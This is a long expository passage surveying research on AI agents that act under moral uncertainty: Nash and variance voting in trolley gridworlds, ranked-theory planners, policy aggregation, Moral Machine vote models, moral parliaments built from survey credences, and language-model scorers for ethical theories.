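The experiments tested the voting rules in gridworlds, which are small maps of squares. A trolley moves one square to the right at each time step. If the agent is standing on the switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley takes the side track. During training, the credences varied at random, as did the number of people on the main track, X, which could be any number from 1 to 10, including fractions. Each version of the experiment had one training run of 10 million time steps. The trained agent was then run once for each combination of 300 values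 of X and 300 credences, and its actions were plotted.

A single training run can't show how much the results vary between runs. In some experiments the plot also kept changing during training, and Ecoffet and Lehman chose from 20 snapshots the one they thought best represented the equilibrium. This affects Nash voting far more than variance voting.

The clearest Nash voting result comes from the ordinary trolley problem, where flipping the switch harms one person and doing nothing harms X people. The agent should be more willing to flip the switch as X grows, but X had no effect on the trained agent, which chose the action favored by the theory with more credence. There is only one decision, so saved votes are worthless and both theories' voting networks use all of theirs. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.4 and the other theory has 0.6, utilitarianism loses the vote by 0.4 to 0.6 whether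 two or ten people are on the track.

When an episode contained two trolley problems, with a new X for the second, the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes, because the utilitarian network did better to save its votes if few people were on the track the first time. Episodes with two problems may be closer to real life, where an agent rarely knows that a decision is its last.

The *double trolley* problem tests whether a rule can produce a compromise. It combines the switch and the large man, with two people now on the side track.

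| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Flipping the switch is nearly as good as pushing according to utilitarianism, and nearly as good as doing nothing according to deontology. Nash voting never chose it, apart from small irregularities in the plot. If utilitarianism has 0.55 of the credence, its network can win by putting its whole budget behind the push, however deontology's network divides its 0.45. Utilitarianism's network therefore gains nothing by compromising on the switch.

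That certainty comes partly from training against a known opponent. In another version, each network represented a theory picked at random in each training episode from utilitarianism, deontology and an altered deontology that counts flipping the switch as worse than the push. The networks had no information about which theory they were voting against, and the agent sometimes flipped the switch in later votes between utilitarianism and ordinary deontology. But training was unstable, so the plot is weak evidence of how often a compromise would occur.

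Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a network might learn to steer the agent into situations where a lot is at stake for the other theory, to make that theory use up its budget. They didn't test this.

### From Nash voting to variance voting

Both flaws come from tactical votes. Suppose instead that a theory's votes must reflect its real preferences, so that the gaps between the votes are proportional to the gaps between the values. The votes must then have the form

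Vₜ(s, a) = (Qₜ(s, a) − β) / α

and all that is left for the theory to choose is β and α. Ecoffet and Lehman show that if votes cost their square, the best choice leads to variance voting:

- β raises or lowers the votes for all the actions equally, so it can't affect which one wins. It does affect the cost, which is lowest when β is the average of the theory's values in that state.
- A smaller α makes every vote larger. The theory wants the smallest α it can afford over the whole episode. With a budget of one unit per action per time step, this is the square root of the average variance of its values.

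The agent therefore takes the action with the highest value of

Σ c(t) × (Qₜ(s, a) − μₜ(s)) / σₜ, summing over all t in T.

Here μₜ(s) is the average value that theory t assigns to the actions available in state s. To get σₜ, the agent takes the variance of the theory's values across the actions in each state, averages it over the states it encounters, and takes the square root.

The proof assumes that the agent passes through the same states however the vote goes, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification. It also depends on the squared cost. With the absolute cost they used in their main Nash voting experiments, the same steps would subtract the median and divide by the average distance from it. So the proof shows how variance voting relates to one form of Nash voting, but doesn't give an independent reason to prefer variance to other measures of spread.

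To learn the values, they use a method called Variance-SARSA. After each step, it moves the estimate of Qₜ(s, a) towards

(theory t's score for the step) + Qₜ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent actually takes there. Q-learning would use the theory's favourite action in place of a′, which is what produces the illusion of control.

### Compromise and stakes

One example is the double trolley with ten people on the track and a credence of 0.5 in each theory. Measuring the variance within this one decision makes the calculation easiest to do by hand.

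| | Push the man | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
| Deontology, rescaled | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total, by credence | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The agent flips the switch, and would do so for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. With three people on the track, the range shrinks to between 32% and 59%. The trained agent behaved similarly. It flipped the switch when the credences were fairly close, and did so over a wider range as the number of people on the track rose.

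This shortcut doesn't explain the trained agent's behaviour in the ordinary trolley problem. With only two options, rescaling within one decision means the theory with more credence always wins, but the trained agent became readier to flip the switch as X rose. This happened because the agent averages the variance over the situations it meets, including all the values of X. Utilitarianism then has one fixed scale, on which the difference between ten deaths and one is larger than the difference between two deaths and one.

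If X is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 10, utilitarianism needs about 84% of the credence to win when two people are on the track but only 37% when there are ten. This is a rough calculation that counts only the moment of decision.

However, the scale now depends on what else the agent expects to encounter. If X ranged from 1 to 100 in training, then by the same calculation utilitarianism would need 86% of the credence for the agent to save ten people, rather than 37%, even though the theories and the case were unchanged. A care robot trained on a few emergencies and one trained on many could therefore treat the same resident differently, so the designer has to decide which mix of situations is right.

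### An option nobody wants

As the earlier "doomsday" example showed, adding an option that harms a large number of people, and that neither theory favours, raises the credence utilitarianism needs to win under variance voting from 0.50 to about 0.89. The rescaled scores for five people on the track show why:

| | Flip the switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.72 | 0.69 | −1.41 |
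| Deontology | 0.59 | 0.82 | −1.41 |

With equal credences, doing nothing now wins by 0.75 to 0.66. Nearly all of utilitarianism's influence goes toward opposing an action that no theory supports. The trained agent shifted the same way, doing nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch.

Nash voting was unaffected, because a network gains nothing by spending votes against doomsday if the other network won't vote for it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that variance voting might avoid the problem by measuring variance only over actions that the agent's current policy takes, but they didn't try this.

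It might also make another problem worse. The variances already depend on the policy, because the agent averages them over the states it visits, and the policy depends on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the policy never settles. Two theories with equal credence disagree about whether to go left or right, and each has the same amount at stake in that choice. If the agent goes left, it reaches a further choice in which the theory that favours left has more at stake. That theory's average variance rises to 1,300, against 1,252 for the other, so its votes shrink and the agent switches to the right. Going right has the opposite effect, so the agent switches back. They expect an agent that can choose at random to settle on going each way half the time, but they haven't tested one. Their trolley agents never got into such a loop.

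When the variances settle, variance voting has an advantage over rescaling each decision separately. The agent then maximises the same weighted sum of the theories' scores in every decision, which fixes an exchange rate between their units. Gustafsson pointed out that an agent with a fixed exchange rate won't follow a plan if every theory rates the same alternative higher. But the variances also depend on the credences, so the exchange rate can change whenever a new argument changes the credences, and Gustafsson's examples involve new arguments.

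### Changing credences after training

A care home may want to update its robot's credences when new residents arrive, but retraining it each time would be slow. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid retraining by giving the networks the credences as an input, along with the state of the world. Each training episode uses new, randomly drawn credences, so the networks learn to act under many combinations. To update the credences after training, the designer only has to change the input. This also allowed one trained agent to produce the results for a plot covering 300 different credences.

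Variance voting needs an extra network that learns to predict each theory's average variance from the credences, because different credences lead the agent to different states, where a theory's variance may differ.

The method makes it easy to change the weights but not the list of theories. Adding an ethics of care would require writing its scoring function, training a network for it, and retraining the existing networks, since their forecasts depend on how the new theory votes.

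### Planning with ranked theories

Later work has mostly replaced either the credences or the theories. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) keep several theories but rank them by priority, allowing ties, instead of giving them credences. The designer tells their agent how likely each action is to lead to each result, and the agent works out a complete plan in advance instead of learning by trial and error.

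Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and may die before the next delivery. He could take some from the house of his neighbour Carla without permission, but she may need it. The planner judges each plan by imagining how it would look afterwards, from each possible outcome. Under a given theory, an outcome of one plan counts against an outcome of another if two things are true:

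- The theory rates it as better.
- The theory would also have rated the plan behind it as better in advance.

Under the second condition, a good decision with an unlucky result isn't open to criticism. If a higher-ranked theory favours the criticised plan, the criticism doesn't count. For each theory, the planner calculates the probability that a plan ends in an outcome open to criticism. It adds these probabilities to get the plan's *non-acceptability*, then chooses the plan with the lowest total.

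In the simplest version, the delivery is two hours away and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, or 84% overall. If he takes the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Under utilitarianism each death counts as −10, so waiting is worth −8.4 on average and taking the insulin −5. If these are the only two plans and utilitarianism is the only theory, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and taking the insulin has 0. But if an absolute ban on theft is added with equal rank, every outcome of taking the insulin is open to criticism, so its non-acceptability rises to 1 and the planner selects waiting.

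Kolker and colleagues describe non-acceptability as a probability, but their formula counts every criticism separately. Taken literally, the formula makes a plan look worse when the planner divides a rival plan's outcomes more finely. This is a version of the problem that near-duplicate options cause for the Borda rule.

The planner was tested on a longer version of the story, with a 200-minute wait, a chance of arrest and the option of leaving money for Carla. Concern for Hal and concern for Carla counted as separate theories.

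| Priorities | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal first | Take the insulin | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft equal | Take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on theft without compensation equal, Carla below them | Take it and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The planner responds sensibly to the priorities, but a ranking represents moral uncertainty only coarsely. It can put Carla first or treat the two equally, but it can't give one theory 60% of the weight and the other 40%. Splitting a theory into two versions of equal rank would also count its criticisms twice.

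The test problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second. Even with shortcuts, the planner examined at least 84% of the combinations. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that call for close ethical scrutiny.

### Voting on whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) also use voting, but the voters are people rather than ethical theories. Each person has a reward function and votes on complete policies, which say what the agent will do in every state. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes methods that apply one collective scoring rule to every decision from methods that combine preferences anew for each decision. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies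 rules meant to give minorities their share of influence over a series of decisions.

Voting on policies is difficult because there are infinitely many of them if the agent may act at random. Alamdari and colleagues represent each policy as a point in a geometric shape. The point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. A policy's Borda score from one voter is the fraction of the shape's volume that contains policies the voter likes less. Multiplying a voter's rewards by ten does not change this score.

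They also define a *max-quantile* rule, which makes the lowest of these fractions as high as possible. They prove that there is always a policy that gives every voter a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many voters there are.

In one simulation, an agent could inspect one of five warehouses at a time to prevent accidents, and each of five voters cared about a different warehouse. When the agent added up the voters' rewards, it almost ignored one voter because some of the others' rewards were on a larger scale. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, averaged 0.44 with this method and about 0.02 under both the Borda and max-quantile rules. These averages cover ten versions of the problem and have small margins of error, so they are more reliable than results from a single training run.

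The mathematics allows a designer to use theories as the voters and multiply their Borda scores by credence. The volume would supply the measure over options that MacAskill's version of the Borda rule needs, but this measure would still depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose one voter wants action A, another wants action B, and the agent may choose at random. The max-quantile rule gives each action a 50% chance. If the designer lists B twice under two names, A's chance drops to 29% because there are more ways to choose B.

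Finding the best policy can also be hard. Alamdari and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the policy that the most voters rank first, unless P equals NP.

### Trolleys in 2026

Simulated tests of moral behaviour are still mostly small grids. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers 98 such tests, nearly all variations on the trolley problem. One resembles the double trolley: doing nothing kills five people, flipping a switch kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. The designer ranks the moral rules, and the agents have no credences and do not vote. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well an agent follows the rules, and it gives each rule far more weight than all the rules below it combined.

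Agents trained only to reach their destination often scored below agents that moved at random. Those trained with penalties for breaking the rules did best. On the switch-or-push problem, with a ranking that puts human lives first, agents trained without penalties averaged 0.16, agents that moved at random averaged 0.25, and agents trained with penalties averaged 0.95.

Agents that behave very differently can both score high on this scale, though. Rosen and colleagues explain the scoring with an example in which a rule against harming anyone by direct force has a weight of 200 and a rule to minimise deaths has a weight of 1. The formula gives 0.997 to an agent that flips the switch and 0.995 to one that lets all five people die.

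*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) trains an agent to learn moral reasons, and which of them take priority, from a judge's corrections instead of using ethical theories. None of these later projects trains an agent to vote over ethical theories by credence, so the evidence on how such a vote works in practice still comes mainly from the four trolley worlds of 2021.

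### What the trolley worlds leave out

These simulated worlds are useful for exposing faults in a voting rule, because one example is enough to show that Nash voting can ignore the stakes or that variance voting can respond to an option nobody wants. They are much weaker evidence that a rule works well, because the experimenters chose every number the rule combined.

The compromise in the double trolley depends on the scores chosen for deontology. Flipping the switch ranks above pushing the man under deontology only because the scoring function gives them −1 and −4 respectively. Some deontologists would say that both actions use a person's life to save others and are equally forbidden. If both score −1, the calculation for ten people and equal credences gives 0.06 to pushing the man, 0.00 to doing nothing and −0.06 to flipping the switch, so the agent pushes him. More training can't settle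 which set of scores represents deontology better.

The credences are equally artificial, because they are just values along a plot axis and nobody asked people how plausible they found the theories. The experiments therefore can't show whether people's answers would produce stable credences, or whether those people would accept what the agent did. No vote included more than two theories, so the experiments also can't show how either rule handles cyclic majorities, or a third theory with low credence that can decide between the other two.

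The agents also never had to work out how many people were on the track or what each object was, because the simulation gave them this information. A care robot would have to recognise that a resident is confused, or that she has asked it to keep a secret. Ecoffet and Lehman say that real applications would need software that can detect bodily harm, emotional reactions and broken rules, and they suggest adding moral scores to existing video games as an intermediate step.

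Their agents could also make mistakes without hurting anyone while learning over millions of steps. Szabo and Modgil warn that learning by trial and error can be disastrous where actions have moral consequences. A real robot would have to do most of its learning in a simulation, and the scale variance voting uses to compare theories would then depend partly on the simulation's mix of emergencies and ordinary days.

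## Studies based on people's recorded choices

The credences in the trolley worlds were invented, but a real agent's credences would have to come from people. The largest source of data so far is the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will inevitably die. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories, in *The Moral Machine experiment*.

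### The Moral Machine as a vote

Each dilemma shows two outcomes. If the car stays on course, it kills one group of one to five characters, and if it swerves, it kills another group instead. The user clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test the effect of gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters, with two dilemmas for each, and the last is random. The website also varies whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

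The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young instead of old raised a character's chance of survival by 49 percentage points. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, so a single worldwide vote would override a difference between cultures.

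The survey has weaknesses as an election. Anyone who found the website could take part, and according to the Valley News, the respondents were mostly younger men. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers. They also concede that it is unrealistic to assume the car knows exactly who will die.

Forcing people to choose between two outcomes is a less obvious problem. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested its effect in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* by asking people which lives a self-driving car should save. Among participants who had to favour one group, 87.7% chose to save women over men. Other participants could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did.

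The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray that the two answers favoring one group mentioned killing, while the answer for equal treatment didn't. However, when Bigman and Gray reworded the equal treatment answer to mention killing, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender. The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users who had used sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. The preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong, and only the preference for people of higher social status disappeared. But the website started each slider at a position that matched the user's earlier choices, which may have discouraged some people from moving it to the middle.

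These results matter for anyone who wants to use the data as a vote, because an answer that people weren't offered can't win. But "treat them equally" doesn't specify what the car should do. A car that ignores gender still has to hit somebody, and people who favour equal treatment may disagree about whether it should then stay on course, save the larger group or choose at random. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reviews other surveys in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even if that didn't produce the most well-being. The Moral Machine rules this out by assuming that the brakes have failed.

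### Letting models of people vote

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that Awad described the survey's original purpose as purely descriptive, yet three of its authors helped to propose a voting system based on the data. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) present that system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. It uses no ethical theories. Models of individual people vote directly on what the car should do, in four steps:

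1. *Collect choices.* The data consist of 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. *Learn.* A computer fits a model of each person's preferences to their choices.
3. *Summarise.* It combines the 1.3 million models into one, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult them all.
4. *Vote.* When a dilemma arises, the car uses the summary model to predict how people would rank the available options, and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

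The model describes every outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men it affects. Each person has a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is the outcome's average value to that person. Their actual judgement on a given day varies around this average along a bell curve. If β stands for the person's weights, and x and z for the numbers that describe two outcomes, the probability that they choose x is

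P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ(v) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v. Someone who values both outcomes equally picks each half the time. If x is worth one point more, they pick it about 84% of the time. The computer looks for the weights that make the person's recorded choices most likely, and the summary model uses the average of everyone's weights.

### Why the voting rule mattered less

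In this system, most voting rules give the same result, because of a property called *swap-dominance*. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. Here is an example with invented shares of the population:

| Ranking with A above B | Share | Same ranking, swapped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33.3% | B, A, C | 25.0% |
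| A, C, B | 16.7% | B, C, A | 8.3% |
| C, A, B | 10.0% | C, B, A | 6.7% |

A swap-dominates both B and C. It has the most first-place rankings, with 50%. It wins under the Borda rule with 1.35 points, against 1.07 for B and 0.58 for C. In pairwise votes, it beats B 60 to 40 and C 75 to 25.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that under their summary model, the option with the highest average value always swap-dominates the rest. They also prove that such an option wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in people's rankings. The Borda rule and several Condorcet methods meet these conditions, but runoffs don't, because an option can lose by gaining support. The car therefore doesn't need to hold a vote. It calculates a weighted sum for each option and picks the option with the highest. This also removes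 the Borda rule's sensitivity to extra options, because an option's sum doesn't depend on what else is available.

However, the theorem doesn't show that the rules would agree about people's actual rankings. A cycle like the one among the manager's three job candidates, who each beat one rival and lost to the other, could never arise in the summary model, because averaging the weights replaces a divided population with a single set of preferences plus random variation. Averaging is more like maximising expected choiceworthiness than holding an election, since it adds up how much each person values each option.

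Averaging people's weights also requires a common scale, which comes from each person's consistency. Someone whose choices closely follow the features gets larger weights than someone who wavers, and so has more influence on the average. With 23 features and about 14 answers per person, many sets of weights will often fit a person's answers perfectly. Multiplying such weights by ten makes the same answers even more likely, so the answers alone can't determine how much influence that person should have. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few to model individuals accurately, and they point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution.

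### How accurate the system is

To test the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters with known weights on ten features of each option. They generated choices from these voters, fitted models to the choices, and compared the Borda winners under the true and fitted weights. To test the summarising step, they compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner across the separate models' rankings.

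| Step tested | Data | Conditions | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Invented | 30 comparisons per voter | 84.3% |
| Learning | Invented | 100 comparisons per voter | 92.4% |
| Summarising | Invented | Many voters | 93.9% |
| Summarising | Moral Machine | 2 options | 98.2% |
| Summarising | Moral Machine | 10 options | 95.1% |

The test on Moral Machine data covers only the summarising step, and not whether the models describe people correctly, because nobody knows which option 1.3 million people would really choose in a new dilemma. The 98.2% figure shows that averaging the models rarely changes the winner, which suggests that the loss of disagreement is a smaller problem in this data than it could be in theory.

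The learning results give some reason to doubt that. With 20 features instead of ten, accuracy after 30 comparisons was only 74.6%, and the Moral Machine has more features and fewer comparisons per person. Having many more voters should cancel some of the errors. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted about 90% of people's comparisons. A care home could get 100 answers from each resident more easily than a website could from each of a million visitors.

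### A parliament of six principles

*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to a vote over human credences in ethical theories. For the 51,122 Moral Machine users who answered all 13 dilemmas exactly once, it calculates how closely each person's choices fit six principles.

| Principle | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, including animals |
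| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice its passengers rather than pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | Do the same, but if that is impossible, avoid swerving |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

Years of life are counted by assuming that children are 10, adults are 35, seniors are 60 and everyone would live to 85. Saving one child therefore preserves 75 years and saving two seniors preserves 50, so hedonistic utilitarianism favours the child, whereas classical utilitarianism favours the two seniors.

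A person's score for a principle is the percentage of their choices that clearly fit it. If a principle doesn't favour either outcome, the choice is ambiguous and doesn't count as a fit. Kuilman and colleagues treat these scores as credences and use them to share out the 100 seats of a moral parliament. The delegates vote by majority, by the Borda rule or by My Favourite Theory, but they don't bargain. Under the Borda rule, each delegate gives an outcome 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 for ambiguous cases.

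One version of the experiment builds a separate parliament from each person's credences, and the other builds a single parliament from the average credences of all 51,122 people. In both versions, Kuilman and colleagues count how many of the six principles each decision respects and how many it violates.

The Borda rule appeared to do well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle in every case. Kuilman and colleagues decline to call it the winner because they are unsure what a tiny difference between rules would mean. Random error was negligible. With about 50,000 observations and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on an average is less than 0.01, so even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

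They argue that the result could have been different if they had turned the theories into principles in another way. Each choice in the data is between two outcomes with certain deaths, while a real car would face probabilities and partial harm. An average also can't show whether a rule behaves acceptably in an unusual case, where one terrible decision may matter more than many slightly better ones. They conclude that it would be misleading to discuss whether Borda is significantly better, and that researchers should first find a sounder basis for the principles and credences.

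### Why two options are too few

The design gives a further reason not to declare either rule the winner. With two options, the Borda rule always agrees with a majority vote in which delegates with no preference abstain. Suppose 40 delegates favour swerving, 35 favour staying on course and 25 have no preference. Under the Borda rule, swerving gets 40 − 35 = 5 points and staying on course gets −5. In the majority vote, swerving wins by 40 to 35. Any difference between the two rules must therefore come from how the majority vote handles delegates with no preference.

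My Favourite Theory can still give a different result from a vote, because several smaller groups of delegates can outvote the largest. But the Moral Machine data contain only choices between two outcomes, so they can't include a compromise like the care robot pressing the resident to tell the nurse herself. They also can't include a cycle, or show what happens when software lists near-duplicates of one action. The philosophical arguments for and against the Borda rule apply to these missing cases.

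The measure of success is also questionable, because counting how many principles a decision respects gives every principle equal weight, however little credence people have in it. By that standard, the best rule would ignore the credences and choose whichever outcome satisfies the most principles. Three of the six principles are versions of utilitarianism, so the result would depend heavily on which principles were listed.

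### From choices to credences

A more basic problem is that the scores may not be credences. Suppose the car can hit a barrier and kill its only passenger, an adult, or hit two adults who are crossing legally. All six principles favour hitting the barrier. Choosing the barrier therefore counts towards a person's score for all six, even if they only care about obeying the law.

The scores also depend on how often a principle applies. Suppose a person cares only about the law, which is relevant in four of their 13 dilemmas, while the number of human lives is relevant in ten. They will follow the law all four times, for a score of 4/13, or 31%. If they happen to save the larger group in five of the ten dilemmas where numbers are relevant, they will score 5/13, or 38%, for classical utilitarianism, and their parliament would have more classical utilitarians than defenders of the law.

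Listing similar theories separately makes this worse. If someone scores 0.8 for saving lives and 0.6 for obeying the law, and these are the only principles, saving lives gets 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the seats. If the designer then splits saving lives into a version that counts animals and one that doesn't, and none of the person's dilemmas includes an animal, both versions score 0.8. Together they get 1.6/2.2, or 73%, of the seats, even though the person's choices haven't changed.

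A better statistical method could correct for these effects, but it would still face a problem with the theories' units. Imagine a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness with credence c in utilitarianism and 1 − c in deontology. Swerving would save X lives on balance, worth X points under utilitarianism, but it would break a rule, which costs D points under deontology. The person swerves if

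c × X > (1 − c) × D.

Suppose they are undecided when X is 6. Their credence in utilitarianism must then be D / (D + 6), which is 0.4 if D is 4 and 0.6 if D is 9. Both combinations predict the same behaviour, because their choices only reveal the credence multiplied by the scores. A robot that serves only this person and maximises expected choiceworthiness with the same scores will also behave the same way under either combination. Under My Favourite Theory, though, it would follow deontology if D is 4 and utilitarianism if D is 9, even though the designer made up the value of D.

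The people whose choices are recorded may not maximise expected choiceworthiness. Someone with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism who always acts on the theory they find most plausible will make the same choices as a convinced utilitarian. A designer who wants to infer credences from choices therefore has to make an assumption about how people deal with moral uncertainty, and philosophers disagree about how they should.

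Some choices may not come from an ethical theory. Someone who lets the trolley kill five people may be following a rule against killing, or may just be reluctant to act. The CNI questionnaire, which *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) describes, is designed to distinguish sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a preference for inaction. Kuilman and colleagues' scores can't separate the last two when patient-centred deontology requires the car not to swerve, because both lead to the same choice.

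People who hold other ethical theories still get credences, but only in the six principles the study includes. Kuilman and colleagues left out virtue ethics, for example, which judges actions by the character they express, because it is hard to turn into a rule about who should die. Software can also misapply a principle that looks clear. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that a car might learn to treat anyone halfway across the road as crossing legally if its training data contained no counterexamples.

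### People who change their answers

People's choices aren't completely stable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, asking which of two patients should get a donated kidney. They repeated six of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial questions, people departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. In the larger study, they did so at most about 1% of the time on uncontroversial questions. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions also made significantly different predictions.

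People changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. This inconsistency does not reliably measure moral uncertainty, because a person who is unsure which theory is right can still settle on the same compromise every time. A person with firm views may also change their answer because they misjudged the details of a complicated case.

Instability matters most for a robot that serves one person. If someone answered 13 dilemmas by tossing a coin, the share of answers that fit a given theory would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, even if the theory favoured one side in every dilemma. Averaging over 51,122 people nearly eliminates this noise, but it doesn't correct errors from overlapping principles or from counting how often each one applies, because those errors push many people's scores in the same direction.

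### Groups instead of theories

A designer could also derive the moral views from the data. Szabo and Modgil mention Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) among the researchers who have used moral uncertainty to combine the values of different groups in society. A *latent class model* can find such groups in choice data. It assumes that the population consists of a few groups with different preferences, and it estimates each group's size and preferences together, without requiring data on who belongs to which group. The designer can then treat the groups as the theories and their sizes as the credences.

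*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* applies this kind of model to Dutch people's choices between lockdown policies. It also fits a separate model with a penalty for any policy that combines more deaths with lower taxes. The penalty is meant to capture an aversion to trading lives for money, which a model that only adds up the effects of deaths and taxes would miss. Choice data can therefore reveal something like a moral prohibition if researchers include a term for it in the model.

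*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) uses a latent class model to group people by the ethical features they want in AI systems, and finds four groups. The researchers chose that number with a formula that balances how well a model fits the data against its complexity. Philosophers' lists of theories often lack such a principled way to decide how many views to count. But the formula can support more groups as the sample grows, and under My Favourite Theory, splitting the largest group could change what the agent does.

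The model also calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each group. These probabilities add up to 1 and look like credences, but a probability of 0.6 means that the respondent's answers don't clearly place them in one group. That respondent may have no moral doubts at all.

A group's preferences also cover only the features in the survey. A programmer can try to apply the reasons behind an ethical theory to a new case, such as a resident's request for secrecy, but can't use a set of weights for deaths and taxes to decide that case. The researchers also name each group only after the model has found it.

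### Asking for priorities directly

Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that some moral priorities can't appear in answers to separate dilemmas. For example, someone may want self-driving cars not to harm one group far more often than another. That priority concerns the whole pattern of the cars' decisions, so it doesn't favour either side in a single crash. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected from people's comparisons, however many questions they answer. Such priorities would be just as hard to include in a vote among theories that score one decision at a time.

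They also consider people who can't decide. In their example, a respondent can save either a thousand people or their own mother from a trolley. Someone who cares strongly about both saving lives and protecting their family may have no settled answer. If a survey forces them to choose, they look like a supporter of whichever side they happen to pick. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

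Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe their priorities, in writing and through structured questions, and then interpreting their choices in light of those answers. They don't ask for credences in ethical theories, and a priority such as protecting one's family may not match any theory on a designer's list. But a designer could learn from the answers whether someone chose the barrier to save lives or to obey the law, which the choice alone can't show. The answers would also record a conflict between two priorities, which a forced choice hides. A divided credence makes the most sense for people with such conflicts.

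## Experiments with language models

The agents in the trolley worlds voted with scores that the experimenters wrote by hand. A care robot would meet too many situations for anyone to score them all this way, but a language model can score an action from a written description. The designer can describe the resident, her heart tablets and her request for secrecy, list the robot's three options, and ask the model to score each one as a utilitarian would. To get scores for deontology, the designer keeps the description and changes the instruction. The evaluators in the automated parliament of Ouwerx and colleagues use this method.

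This doesn't make the scores comparable across theories, since a 0.9 for utilitarianism and a 0.9 for deontology needn't stand for equally strong reasons.

### Three theories and one verdict

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built an early system of this kind. They trained three copies of DeBERTa, a language model that classifies text, on ETHICS, a collection of everyday situations labelled by crowdworkers. Each copy scores an action differently:

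- The utilitarian copy outputs a number for how much well-being the situation involves.
- The deontological copy outputs the probability that the action is permissible for a human being.
- The virtue copy picks the character trait that best fits the action from a list of 695. The score is how positive the word for that trait is.

Takeshita and colleagues give the three theories equal weight, which they justify with a survey of philosophers in which support was 32% for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics. They call their rule MEC, but it divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, as variance voting does. With two options and equal weights, the rule picks the option that at least two of the three theories prefer.

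The main test used short sentences about everyday conduct, which crowdworkers had labelled by common sense.

| Model | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 76.5% |
| Deontology | 71.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 77.1% |
| All three combined | 82.3% |

The combination did best, but combining three imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy for reasons unrelated to ethics. If these three made their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote would be right about 84.5% of the time. The sentences also avoid controversial topics, so the test provides little evidence about cases where the theories conflict, which are the cases where a vote matters.

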